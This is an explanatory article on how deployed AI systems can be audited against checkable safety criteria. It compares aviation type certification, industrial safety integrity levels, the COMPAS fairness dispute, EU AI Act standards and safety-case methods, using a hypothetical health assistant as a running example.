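# Auditing deployed AI systems against checkable safety criteria when users and operating environments vary

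## What a safety audit checks and what a certified design holds fixed

A safety audit is a systematic check of a system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria. The auditor gathers and records evidence, then gives a verdict. Regulators have long relied on such checks for aircraft, cars and medical devices, which usually leave the factory in a known form and go to known users for a known purpose. This is rarely true of artificial intelligence (AI) systems offered to the public. The supplier may replace the model after a few months, people find unplanned uses for it, and users vary by place and from month to month. Auditors of such a system can borrow a good deal from aviation, but they cannot assume that the system will be the same next year.

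### Criteria, evidence and verdicts

A criterion is a statement about a system that evidence can show to be met or not met. "The car stops from 100 km/h within 40 metres on a dry road" is a criterion, while "The brakes are good" is too vague to be one. The threshold here is 40 metres, the measured value beyond which the car no longer meets the criterion. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), lists laws, published standards and an organisation's own policies among the possible sources of criteria. A company can therefore pass an audit against rules that it wrote itself, even if those rules are lax.

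*Audit evidence*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), gives ISO's definition of the term as records, statements of fact or other information that are relevant to the audit criteria and can be verified. An engineer's word that the brakes passed counts only if there is a test log, or something else, to check it against. A companion entry, ERA's *Audit*, requires that the people who carry out an audit not be responsible for the thing they audit. This rule still allows internal audits by other staff.

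In standards language, the formal verdict is called an attestation. *Attestation*, a glossary entry from the European data-infrastructure project Gaia-X, reproduces the ISO definition of the term as a statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated that the requirements are met. An attestation conveys assurance but does not by itself give a legal guarantee.

Assurance is justified confidence that a safety claim is true, and also the work that produces this confidence. Conformity assessment is a narrower procedure that shows whether a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. A car may meet every requirement and still be dangerous because the requirements left out a hazard. EU law requires some AI systems to undergo conformity assessment before they can be placed on the market. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues,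 2026) explains that the Act requires this only for systems it classes as high-risk.

An auditor can examine a product, a process or a whole organisation, and a result for one doesn't establish the others. For a car's brakes, a product audit measures stopping distances. A process audit checks whether the factory tests each car as its procedure requires. An audit of the organisation checks whether the company has the people, records and authority to notice a bad batch and recall it. In *AI Certification*, Kuch and Kirmes, who work at Germany's national accreditation body, match each object to its own kind of assessment. In their scheme, auditors audit the organisation, laboratories test or inspect datasets and models, and certification covers the complete AI system. AI researchers call all of these audits.

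A well-run company can release a bad model, and a certificate for the company's AI management system doesn't measure how often the model fails. Anyone who wants that figure has to test the product. Kuch and Kirmes nevertheless call these certificates "the only trust anchor available" for complex models whose inner workings nobody can read. They argue that standards bodies have not yet agreed on how to measure properties such as robustness or what value is good enough, so assessors have to work indirectly, through the company's management system and through monitoring. That may be a fair account of what an accredited body could certify when they wrote.

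### What an airliner's type certificate holds fixed

Airliners are the standard example of a product that auditors can define precisely. An aviation authority must approve a new model's design before an airline can put the model into service. This approval, called a type certificate, covers only the design, and each aircraft built to it needs its own papers. *21.A.11 Scope*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), sets out the European rules. An aircraft's type certificate includes the type design, the operating limitations, the instructions for keeping the aircraft airworthy, and "operational suitability data", which cover, among other things, what pilots and mechanics must learn about the type. A certified design is therefore one approved in a defined configuration, which the maker may not change without further approval.

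EASA (2025) summarizes all this for the Airbus A320 family in a 185-page data sheet that covers fifty models. The parts that matter for AI are the configuration, the operating limits, the users and the maintenance.

The configuration covers even small details. Some A320 engines have an optional function called "bump", and an airline may not fit one engine with it and one without it to the same aircraft. Airlines can retrofit certain upturned wingtips to aircraft with one family of engines only if they have also made another modification. Certification tests also depend on controlling the configuration. Before each test, the maker has to verify that the test specimen adequately matches the proposed design. If EASA is to witness the test, the maker may not then change anything that would invalidate that match. If the design changes after the test, the maker has to analyse the differences and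 may have to repeat the test. The American rules, in eCFR's *Part 21—Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, likewise forbid changes between the maker's own conformity check and the official test.

An AI system's configuration is the exact model version, prompts, filters, tools and settings it runs with. Often no single company controls all of it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many applications run on a model owned by someone else, who may update it without notice, so the application's owner cannot count on freezing what the auditor approved. A company that runs its own copy of a model can leave it unchanged for as long as it likes. An auditor can also ask for a frozen copy, but the verdict then applies only to that copy, and the public may be using a different version a week later. More fundamentally,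 Lee and colleagues note, engineers design an aircraft to a specification, while developers discover much of what a large model can do only after they have trained it. Even a frozen copy can therefore behave in ways its developers did not expect.

The A320's operating limits are mostly numbers. Its maximum operating speed is 350 knots or Mach 0.82, and its maximum altitude is 39,100 feet unless the aircraft has one of two modifications that raise it. Its weight is also limited, and it may use only approved fuels. The crew can read speed and altitude from instruments and see when they are about to exceed a limit. A public chatbot's limits are usually sentences in its instructions or terms of use, and no instrument shows users when a question falls outside them. Other fields have tools for writing down such limits, such as the operational design domain of an automated car and the intended purpose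 in EU law, but chatbot users can still type whatever they want. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the problem this creates for an audit. If the auditor judges the system only on use "within reason", someone has to decide what is reasonable and filter the records of real use accordingly, and this filtering introduces its own errors.

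Limits also make testing practical. For most powered aircraft above a small size, EASA requires flight tests that cover the variety of uses likely in routine service, including training. These tests must include at least 150 hours of operation, or 300 if the aircraft has a type of turbine engine new to certified aircraft. A few hundred hours can represent decades of service partly because people know in advance roughly what routine service will involve, whereas they learn how a chatbot is routinely used after its release.

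The A320 needs at least two pilots trained on the type. European law tied that training to the aircraft's design only fairly recently. Before that, national authorities approved the training for each type. EASA's *Opinion No 07/2011* (2011) noted that courses for maintenance staff could differ in length and subjects. It proposed that the designer write a minimum syllabus for pilots and for the mechanics who certify repairs, and that EASA approve it together with the aircraft. EASA said it hoped this would help in "closing the gap between airworthiness and operations", and the proposal became law. Licences come under separate rules, and the type certificate adds the minimum that training for this aircraft must contain.

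Pilots learn an aircraft from an approved course, but people need no course or licence to use a public AI system, and chatbot users mostly learn from the chatbot itself. Nobody controls such a system's user population, meaning the people who use it and the proportions of different groups among them. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of teachers who plan lessons with the same model that programmers use to write software, and they warn that a single figure across all tasks needs careful handling to describe the model fairly. They add that users change their behaviour in response to what a system tells them.

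Maintenance keeps an airliner in the state that the authority approved. Some parts have a fixed safe life, some inspections are compulsory, and the maintenance programme depends on the aircraft's configuration. On certain A320s, for example, one modification moves a trigger point in the programme from 48,000 flights or 60,000 flight hours to 60,000 flights or 120,000 hours. Software does not wear out, but an AI system can drift, meaning that its inputs, users or behaviour change after the assessment. A mechanic who replaces a worn part restores the aircraft to its approved design, whereas a developer who fixes a chatbot changes the prompt, the filter or the model, and so changes the design itself. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, such corrections have to happen quickly and while the system is running, which rules out retraining the whole model. Because fixing an AI system can take it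 outside its certificate, rules on modification matter much more for AI than for aircraft.

Certified airliners do change. The A320 data sheet reached its sixtieth issue in October 2025. EASA also expects the makers of large aeroplanes to keep checking, from service experience, whether the assumptions behind their structural maintenance still hold, and American rules require a certificate holder to report certain failures within 24 hours of establishing that they occurred. The certificate fixes the process that a change must follow, and it also ties the four conditions together. EASA found the A320 capable of extended flights on routes far from an airport, but only when airlines configure, maintain and operate it as a particular document prescribes, and an airline still needs separate permission to fly them. Few AI systems have anything comparable to these controls on change and use.

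### Narrow systems, general models and agents

The four conditions loosen more for some kinds of AI than for others. The table compares three typical cases. The narrow system is software that marks possible fractures on X-rays in one hospital.

| | Narrow system in a known setting | General model built into many products | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | One version, which the hospital can hold | One company's model, with prompts and filters from many others | The model plus every program, website and account it can reach |
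| Operating limits | One task, one kind of image | Different in each product | Limits on actions as well as on answers |
| Users | Staff whom the hospital can train | Different in each product, often the public | Whoever sets the task, while others may bear the results |
| Maintenance | Updates that the hospital can test first | One update can change many products at once | Connected tools change on their own schedules |

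The X-ray software is similar enough to an aircraft instrument that much of the older method still applies. Auditing a general model alone leaves most of the safety question unanswered, because each product that uses the model has different users and filters. Agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, are even harder to audit. Their operating context, meaning everything around a system that affects its safety, includes tools that belong to third parties, and a mistake may be a deleted file or a payment, which nobody can ignore as they might a bad answer.

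### An example: the health assistant

A hypothetical assistant answers the public's health questions. Its provider, the organisation that supplies it, built it on another company's general model. Its deployers, the organisations that put it to use, are clinics and insurers that offer it on their websites. All the numbers given for the assistant are also invented.

The audit's only criterion is that the assistant fails to advise urgent care in at most 2% of conversations that describe an emergency. For example, it would be a failure if a man described crushing chest pain and the assistant gave him advice about indigestion. The assistant can fail in up to 20 of 1,000 emergency conversations and still meet the criterion. The number of non-emergency conversations, such as those about sunburn or vitamin tablets, does not affect the failure rate.

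All four conditions can vary here. The general model's developer can update it, and a new filter may cut off some warnings. People may ask about a relative, a pet or a drug bought abroad. One user names the symptoms exactly, while another writes in a second language and mentions the chest pain last. If a newspaper recommends the assistant to pensioners, its users change within days even though the software stays the same.

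According to ISO's guide, the auditor in an ordinary audit sets the scope and criteria, collects and verifies information, reaches findings and conclusions, writes the report, and follows it up, in that order. In an audit of the health assistant, several of these steps become separate problems, and each depends on the result of the one before.

1. Someone has to turn "safe for people with health questions" into a statement that evidence can settle, including what counts as an emergency and as advice to seek urgent care.
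2. Test results say nothing about real patients until an argument connects them to the claim of safety. This argument is the safety case.
3. The argument holds only for certain uses and users, so the provider has to state which, and find ways to keep the assistant within them.
4. The auditor then needs enough emergency conversations, in a mix that resembles the real one, to tell a rate below 2% from a rate above it.
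5. An acceptable average can hide a group of users, or a clinic, for whom the assistant fails far more often, so the auditor has to look at them separately.
6. When the model, the filter or the permitted use changes, someone has to decide whether the old verdict still stands.
7. If it does not, the auditor has to test the new version, preferably without repeating everything.
8. Users can change even when the software does not, so someone has to keep checking the criterion while the assistant is in use.
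9. All of this needs an auditor who is independent of the provider and can see the configuration, the test results and the records of use.

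## How a broad safety aim becomes a checkable criterion

The health assistant's criterion, a failure rate of at most 2% in conversations that describe an emergency, is the result of a series of decisions that starts with the aim "safe for people with health questions". A different choice at any step can change the verdict. ETSI, one of the European Union's three official standards bodies, sets out rules for deriving such criteria in *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026). Under these rules, a provider starts from a source such as a law and names the qualities at stake, such as accuracy or robustness. It then lists the risks to each quality, writes requirements that address those risks, and chooses a metric and a measurement method for each requirement. Anyone who reads a result should be able to trace it back to its legal source.

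### From aim to verdict

The aim is that the assistant doesn't harm people who ask it health questions. Nobody can test that directly, so the provider lists hazards, the ways harm could happen. The assistant might reassure someone having a heart attack, who then stays at home. It might recommend a dangerous dose or frighten healthy people into going to hospital. The audit's only criterion concerns missed emergencies, so passing it doesn't show that the doses are safe. ETSI lets a provider accept a risk instead of reducing it, and the assessment then leaves that risk out. Readers therefore need the list of accepted risks as much as the result.

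The assistant must advise urgent care whenever a user describes an emergency. The metric is the share of emergency conversations in which it doesn't, so auditors need to define both "emergency" and "advises urgent care". Suppose a conversation counts as an emergency if at least two of three emergency doctors, reading only what the user wrote, would have sent the person to hospital at once. A heart attack that the user described as mild heartburn might then not count.

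"Advises urgent care" is just as ambiguous. Suppose that in 1,000 emergency conversations the assistant never mentions hospital in 12, and mentions it only in the last line of a long reply in another 15. If any mention counts as advice, the failure rate is 1.2% and the assistant passes. If the advice has to come first, the rate is 2.7% and the same assistant fails. Both definitions are defensible, so someone has to choose one before seeing the results. Otherwise the provider can pick the definition its assistant passes.

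The next step after setting the threshold is to define the measurement method, including where the conversations come from, who reads them, and what happens when the readers disagree. ETSI requires a unit for each metric, a stated frequency of measurement, and an account of the known sources of uncertainty. It also calls for a high degree of automation, which a panel of doctors does not offer, so the provider would probably use another AI model to imitate the panel. ETSI's rules then require the uncertainty assessment to cover that model too. The provider would have to find out how often the model and the doctors disagree before it could reach a verdict by simply comparing the result with the threshold.

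### Failure rates, processes and goals

Engineers who build emergency shutdown systems for chemical plants have used numerical targets for decades. Their main standard, IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each a band of failure rates. If a safety function has to act no more than once a year, the rate is the probability that it fails when needed. If it acts more often or continuously, the rate is the number of dangerous failures per hour.

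| Level | Failures per demand, for rare demands | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent or constant demands |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

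Suppose the pressure in a tank would reach a dangerous level once in ten years, and the plant's owner will accept an explosion at most once in 5,000 years. The shutdown valve may then fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, which puts it in safety integrity level (SIL) 2. This calculation works because the owner can estimate how often the valve will be needed.

The same table shows how much the unit matters for the health assistant. Its 2% miss rate per emergency falls within the band for SIL 1. But the assistant handles emergencies far more often than once a year, so the hourly column applies. If it handles ten emergency conversations an hour and misses 2% of them, it fails about once every five hours, which is 20,000 times the highest hourly rate in SIL 1. An hourly total may be unfair to an assistant serving a whole country, since it arguably does the work of thousands of separate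 advisers, but somebody still has to choose which unit to use.

For each safety integrity level, IEC 61508 recommends techniques for writing and testing software. These are process criteria, meaning that they concern how people work. The standard does not rely on measured failure rates for software because software fails through design mistakes rather than wear, and because demonstrating a rate of even one failure per 100 million hours would take more than 11,000 years of testing on a single machine.

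EN 18286, a European standard on quality management for AI providers, consists of criteria of this kind. According to *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), a page from CEN-CENELEC, the two bodies that published the standard, it covers how a provider in any sector sets up, runs and maintains its quality management system. BSI, the British standards body, lists the activities that such a system should cover under the AI Act, including data management, testing, monitoring after release and the management of changes. An auditor might check, for example, that the provider has a written procedure for testing new versions and that staff followed it for every version released that year.

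Process criteria have an advantage for systems that change, because a procedure set in March still applies to the June version, while a failure rate measured in March describes only the March version. The disadvantage is that staff can faithfully follow a procedure that contains a bad test.

Other criteria state a goal and leave the means open. In July 2026 the European Union adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which bans AI systems that make intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers general image generators that could foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable and adequate safeguards. The recitals mention many possible safeguards, from cleaning the training data to filtering the output, and leave the choice to the provider. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or "sufficiently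 reduce" their likelihood, with foreseeable misuse taken into account. UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving products, similarly lets developers choose how to argue that their product is safe.

A broad safety goal works well when users are unpredictable, because a provider can't use obvious misuse as an excuse. However, an auditor can't check a word like "sufficiently" until someone attaches a number or a comparison to it. The state of the art also advances, so a generator that was adequate in 2026 could be inadequate by 2028 even if its software doesn't change. In practice, a goal usually needs a specific process or number before an audit can begin.

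### ETSI's example: personal data in support tickets

ETSI works through a fictional case, from the law to the verdict, in which a company, ACME, makes an assistant that summarizes customers' support tickets and drafts replies for staff. The hazard is that the assistant repeats a name, email address or phone number in a summary or log, where the wrong person may read it.

ACME starts from two articles of EU law. Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to build data protection into the design of their systems, and Article 15 of the AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. ACME's compliance staff condense these into one aim, keeping readable personal data out of outputs and logs, which they classify under privacy and accountability. The requirement repeats this aim and adds that ACME must check every week and whenever it deploys a new version.

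The metric is the proportion of outputs and log entries in which ACME's scanners detect personal data, and the threshold is 0.5%. One scanner is a language model that recognizes names, and the other searches for patterns typical of email addresses and phone numbers. In July 2025, they flag 0.3% of entries, so the automatic report records a pass and labels the system "conformant".

The chain is clear enough that readers can find its weak points. Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, and a ticket assistant is probably not one. ACME's report cites both laws but traces the requirement only to the GDPR. More seriously, the requirement allows no personal data, while the threshold allows it in one entry out of 200, so ACME could leak personal data in 500 of 100,000 entries and still conform.

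ETSI explains that a threshold of zero is often impractical because detection tools raise false alarms, and that ACME's engineers documented anything below 0.5% as an acceptable risk. False alarms justify tolerating some flagged entries, but not real leaks. ETSI requires a provider to justify its threshold by the intended use and the deployment context, which for ACME ought to include how a leak would affect the customer.

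The metric also mixes replies with log entries. If 90,000 of the 100,000 entries are routine log lines without personal data, all 300 flagged entries are among the other 10,000, a rate of 3%.

The scanners themselves are the largest gap. The measured rate depends on the true rate, on the share of leaks that the scanners detect, and on the share of clean entries that they flag by mistake:

measured rate = detection rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

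If the scanners find only half of all leaks and raise no false alarms, a measured 0.3% means a true rate of 0.6%, and the system fails. At that measured rate and with no false alarms, the system passes only if the scanners find at least 60% of leaks. False alarms raise the measured rate. If the scanners find half of all leaks but also flag 0.1% of clean entries, a measured 0.3% means a true rate of about 0.4%, and the system passes.

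ACME's record omits the scanners' detection and false-alarm rates, although ETSI requires the provider to assess the uncertainty of AI components such as the name scanner. ACME could estimate the detection rate by planting invented names and numbers in test tickets and counting how many the scanners find, provided that the planted data resemble real data. Repeating the leak measurement every week, as ETSI's procedure does, would not correct for missed leaks, because a scanner that misses half of all leaks will miss about half every week.

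### Who chooses the threshold, and on what grounds

ACME's own engineers choose the 0.5%. The owner of a chemical plant usually derives the equivalent figure from a level of risk that the company or a regulator has declared tolerable. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for instance, treats a yearly risk of death from a hazardous industry as tolerable only up to 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public.

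A threshold can also rest on a comparison with whatever the system replaces, or on what engineers can achieve at the time, and these grounds may lead to very different numbers. If the health assistant handles 50,000 emergency conversations a year, a 2% failure rate means that it fails to tell 1,000 people to go to hospital when they should. The assistant is an improvement if users would otherwise have rung a nurse helpline that misses 5% of emergencies, but it does harm if they would otherwise have called an ambulance. The case for 2% therefore depends on who the users are and what alternatives they have. When the mix of users changes, the threshold can lose its justification even if the failure rate stays the same.

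Providers have an interest in a lenient threshold, and the people who are harmed by failures are rarely present when it is set. The problem grows when one company builds on another's product. ETSI allows ACME's assessment to query a supplier's results automatically and include them, so that each company vouches for its own part. ACME then also adopts the supplier's thresholds, which the supplier may have chosen with other customers in mind.

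ETSI hopes that official European standards will supply some metrics and thresholds. This will be hard for AI in general. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists exam scoring, the sorting of job applications and robot-assisted surgery among the high-risk uses, and no single error rate would make sense for all of them. A general standard can more plausibly specify how a provider must justify a threshold and who must agree to it.

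### The COMPAS dispute

Even when auditors agree on the data and the threshold, their choice of metric can determine whether a system passes. The best-known example is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. *Machine Bias*, a 2016 analysis by Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organization ProPublica, examined COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who had no new arrest within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, but only 23% of white defendants.

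Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that this was the wrong comparison. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again, so a given score meant roughly the same for both groups. If an auditor had allowed a gap of five percentage points, COMPAS would have failed on ProPublica's metric, with a gap of 21 points, and passed on Northpointe's, with a gap of four.

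Neither side had miscalculated. In these data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a new arrest, and this difference in base rates makes the conflict unavoidable. Suppose a program scores two groups of 1,000 people, in which 500 and 400 will reoffend. If it flags 70% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend, then it wrongly flags 233 of the 500 people who will not reoffend in the first group (47%) and 187 of the 600 in the second (31%). Alexandra Chouldechova proved in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that whenever base rates differ, no imperfect score can give both groups the same error rates and the same rate of reoffending among the people it flags.

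Someone therefore has to decide which kind of equality the criterion requires. A judge who relies on a score has reason to want Northpointe's, while a defendant who would not reoffend but may be jailed because of the score has reason to want ProPublica's. Both metrics also count arrests instead of crimes, so any bias in whom the police arrest affects them too. "The program treats both groups fairly" becomes a criterion only when someone has settled these questions, and anyone who settles them after seeing the data is choosing the result of the audit.

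### What checkable criteria leave out

Some critics think that checkable criteria push people toward what they can count and away from what matters. There is good evidence for this in other fields. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes how English ambulance services responded to a target of reaching most life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Some services' records showed a suspicious number of arrivals just inside the limit, and staff had "corrected" some of the times.

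The health assistant could reach a perfect score without fraud by telling everybody to go to hospital, even people with minor problems such as sunburn. ETSI's rules limit the audit in a less obvious way, because they accept a source of requirements only if someone can derive metrics from it. The audit might therefore never include a clinic's promise to treat patients with respect.

Defenders of explicit criteria can reply that leaving criteria unwritten doesn't restore the values they neglect. An auditor who relies on a general sense of what is safe still applies a threshold, but the provider cannot challenge it and patients cannot know what it is. People can criticize ACME's 0.5% threshold because ACME wrote it down and gave a reason. The COMPAS dispute became productive once both sides had named their metrics, because other researchers could then work out why the two sides disagreed.

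The reply seems right that criteria should be written down, but it does not show that written criteria are enough. Contesting a criterion also takes data, and ProPublica had the scores only because Florida's public records law let it request them. Some of the damage is avoidable. A second criterion could limit how often the assistant sends people to hospital needlessly, so that it could not pass by sending everyone there. Auditors could also be required to report any serious problem they notice, even if no criterion covers it.

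### The EU's late standards

*Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021) interprets the draft of the EU's AI Act as a plan for auditing AI across Europe and identifies seven aspects that lawmakers should amend or clarify. Its main recommendations are that the EU translate vague concepts into verifiable criteria and strengthen the safeguards for cases in which providers assess themselves. These recommendations are linked, because a provider that both defines a term such as "appropriate" and judges its own product against that definition will seldom fail the assessment.

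The final Act still requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Lawmakers left most of the detail to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. Providers may still show compliance in other ways. ETSI's specification for continuous auditing is not a cited harmonised standard, so following it does not create that presumption.

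EN 18286 is the first standard to reach this point under the AI Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 was published in the Official Journal. The standard supports Article 17 of the Act, on quality management, but the vague words about accuracy and robustness are in Article 15, so CEN-CENELEC's claim that it "changes everything" is too strong. CEN-CENELEC also calls EN 18286 one of the first building blocks of a larger set, which is meant to cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging too.

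The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's July regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU product laws, such as medical devices. Lawmakers cited the late arrival of standards and guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. They feared that keeping the original date would raise costs unjustifiably, because companies would have had to comply without the technical solutions that standards provide.

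There is also a dispute about who writes the standards. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* describes a complaint that the standards bodies need not disclose who works on the standards and do not publish minutes of their meetings. The complainant, which the European Commission identifies as the civil society organization Corporate Europe Observatory, also argued that the Commission had failed to ensure a balance of interests. Consumers did have some voice in EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* credits ANEC, which represents consumers in European standard-setting, with contributing from the beginning.

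The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, decided the case on 25 November 2026. Her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. The Commission had taken steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she urged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent. Her office announced the decision two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, and the standards bodies are private organizations. If a future standard sets an error rate that a patients' group considers too high, the group may still be unable to find out who proposed it or why.

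## How a safety case connects test results to a claim of safety

A test result covers only the conversations in the test, even when everybody accepts the criterion. Suppose the health assistant misses 12 of 1,000 test emergencies. Its 1.2% failure rate is below the 2% threshold, but patients need to know how often it will miss emergencies next month, on websites that the testers may never have seen. A safety case is the written argument that connects the test result to a claim about this wider use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends that developers of the most capable models use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough for the setting in which it operates. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice to three British disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough chemical explosion of 1974 and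 the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

### The parts of a safety case

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, and evidence is whatever establishes a fact, such as a test log. The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim. Context fixes what the words in a claim mean, and an assumption is something the authors rely on without proving.

In Hawkins's example, the main claim is that an insulin pump is adequately safe for routine use. The claim's context identifies the pump by its design document, takes the definition of "routine use" from the user's guide, and defines "adequately safe" as having reduced every hazard as far as is reasonably practicable. The main claim is then split into one claim for each hazard: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. These claims are divided further until evidence directly supports each of the smallest ones.

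Engineers usually draw a safety case as a chart. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) describes the two common notations, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). Both build on the work of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in the 1950s studied arguments whose conclusions are probable rather than certain. A table is enough for a small case, such as this one for the health assistant.

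| Label | Part | Content |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Main claim | The assistant handles emergencies acceptably safely on the clinics' and insurers' websites |
| X1 | Context | "The assistant" means the May version, with its recorded model, prompt, filter and settings |
| X2 | Context | "Acceptably safely" means failing to advise urgent care in at most 2% of emergency conversations |
| R1 | Argument | A version that rarely fails in conversations like the real ones will rarely fail in the real ones |
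| C2 | Claim | The May version stayed within 2% in the test |
| E1 | Evidence | Test log with 12 failures in 1,000 emergency conversations |
| C3 | Claim | The test conversations resemble the real ones |
| E2 | Evidence | The provider took them from a year of messages to one clinic |
| A1 | **Assumption about users** | Insurers' customers describe emergencies as that clinic's patients do |
| A2 | **Assumption about users** | Next year's users will resemble last year's |
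| A3 | **Assumption about users** | People read the advice and can get to a hospital |
| C4 | Claim | The websites run the version that the provider tested |
| E3 | Evidence | Version records from every website on the day of release |
| A4 | **Assumption about setting** | The model's developer does not change the model under the same name |
| A5 | **Assumption about setting** | No website cuts off or hides part of a reply |

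The test log supports only C2. The entries below C2 in the table are meant to extend the test result to the public, and most of them rest on assumptions. The provider could remove A1 by narrowing C1 to the one clinic, but the case would then no longer cover the insurers.

Hawkins recommends keeping this main argument separate from the reasons to trust its parts, such as the doctors' qualifications or the completeness of the log. Mixing the two makes the case long, and readers lose track of how the system controls its risks. He also separates the claims that depend on whoever operates the system from the rest. The clinics and insurers would be responsible for A5, since the provider doesn't control their websites.

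### How auditors use UL 4600

UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (UL, 2023), is the American standard for self-driving products and specifies what a safety case has to cover. It applies to the vehicle and to any infrastructure, services and support processes that the vehicle's safety relies on. The topics in UL's overview include risk analysis, testing, data integrity, the product's life cycle and its interaction with people who are not driving.

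UL 4600 sets no pass/fail performance thresholds and no acceptable level of risk. A developer's safety case must cover pedestrians, for example, and might claim that the vehicle steers around those it detects and stops when it cannot steer around them. The developer also has to decide how often the vehicle may fail to do so. UL describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and expects design teams to add topics to its lists. A company could therefore meet the standard with a complete, orderly safety case for a vehicle that most people would consider too dangerous.

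*Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's main contributors, explains that an assessor and experts on the development team check different aspects of a safety case. The assessor, who must be independent but may work for the same company, mainly audits whether the case is complete and whether each claim can be traced to its support. The experts assess the technical substance. The assessor's report states how far the developer met the standard without revealing the contents of the case, and the developer need not show the case to anyone outside the company.

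This arrangement leaves the hardest questions to the people who built the product. In the health assistant's case, an assessor would see that C3 has evidence behind it, but under UL 4600 the provider's own staff would decide the technical question of whether one clinic's messages are good enough evidence.

The third edition came out in March 2023, a year after the second. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Discussing Autonomous Trucking Standards with International Stakeholders* (2023), it added self-driving trucks and vehicles that travel as a team, such as a platoon. The developer may write the safety case for one truck as a member of the team or for the whole team, as long as no vehicle becomes less safe. The edition also added hazards after a crash, such as a wreck in a dangerous position or parts that start moving while rescuers work on it. It replaced "first responder" with "emergency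 responder" and expanded the examples to cover more of the people who may be at the scene.

Developers can take numerical criteria from elsewhere. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) combines UL 4600 with ISO 5083, which contributes risk criteria and validation metrics. Another gap in UL 4600 matters more for chatbots: the standard assumes that nobody drives or supervises the vehicle, and it leaves out whether a human driver stays alert. The health assistant depends on its users to describe the emergency and then act on the advice.

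### Arguments for systems that keep changing

Lee and colleagues, at the Australian research agency CSIRO, reviewed 112 studies to find out how people build safety cases for AI. In the classical method, engineers list a system's hazards by working out how each component could fail. The system gives the same output for the same input, so the safety argument holds until the design changes. With a large model, small changes in wording can change the answer, testers keep discovering new hazards, and for some tasks nobody knows the correct answer.

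Lee and colleagues therefore favour claims that include their own limits. These are their main types, with examples for the health assistant.

| Type of claim | Example | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | The assistant is acceptably safe for health questions | A serious hazard that the authors missed |
| Marginal (relative to a baseline) | It misses no more emergencies than the nurse helpline | The helpline's callers had easier symptoms to recognize |
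| Constrained | It is safe for adults who write in English | Teenagers start to use it |
| Capability-limited | It cannot order drugs, because it has no access to a pharmacy | A clinic connects it to one |

The types of argument used in safety cases differ in how much they prove. A safety case can be based on the claim that several safeguards work together, that the system does no worse than a baseline, that its estimated risk is below a threshold, that engineers found and removed the cause of an earlier failure, that the system lacks a dangerous ability, or that it follows a recognized standard. Safeguards add less protection than they appear to when they share a weakness. If a filter and a human reviewer each miss 10% of bad answers, together they miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same ones. Arguments from standards can be weaker still. In one example, the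 argument is that a system is safe because it follows "our safety framework" and no system that follows the framework poses unacceptable risks. If the company wrote the framework, it needs a separate safety case to support the second premise.

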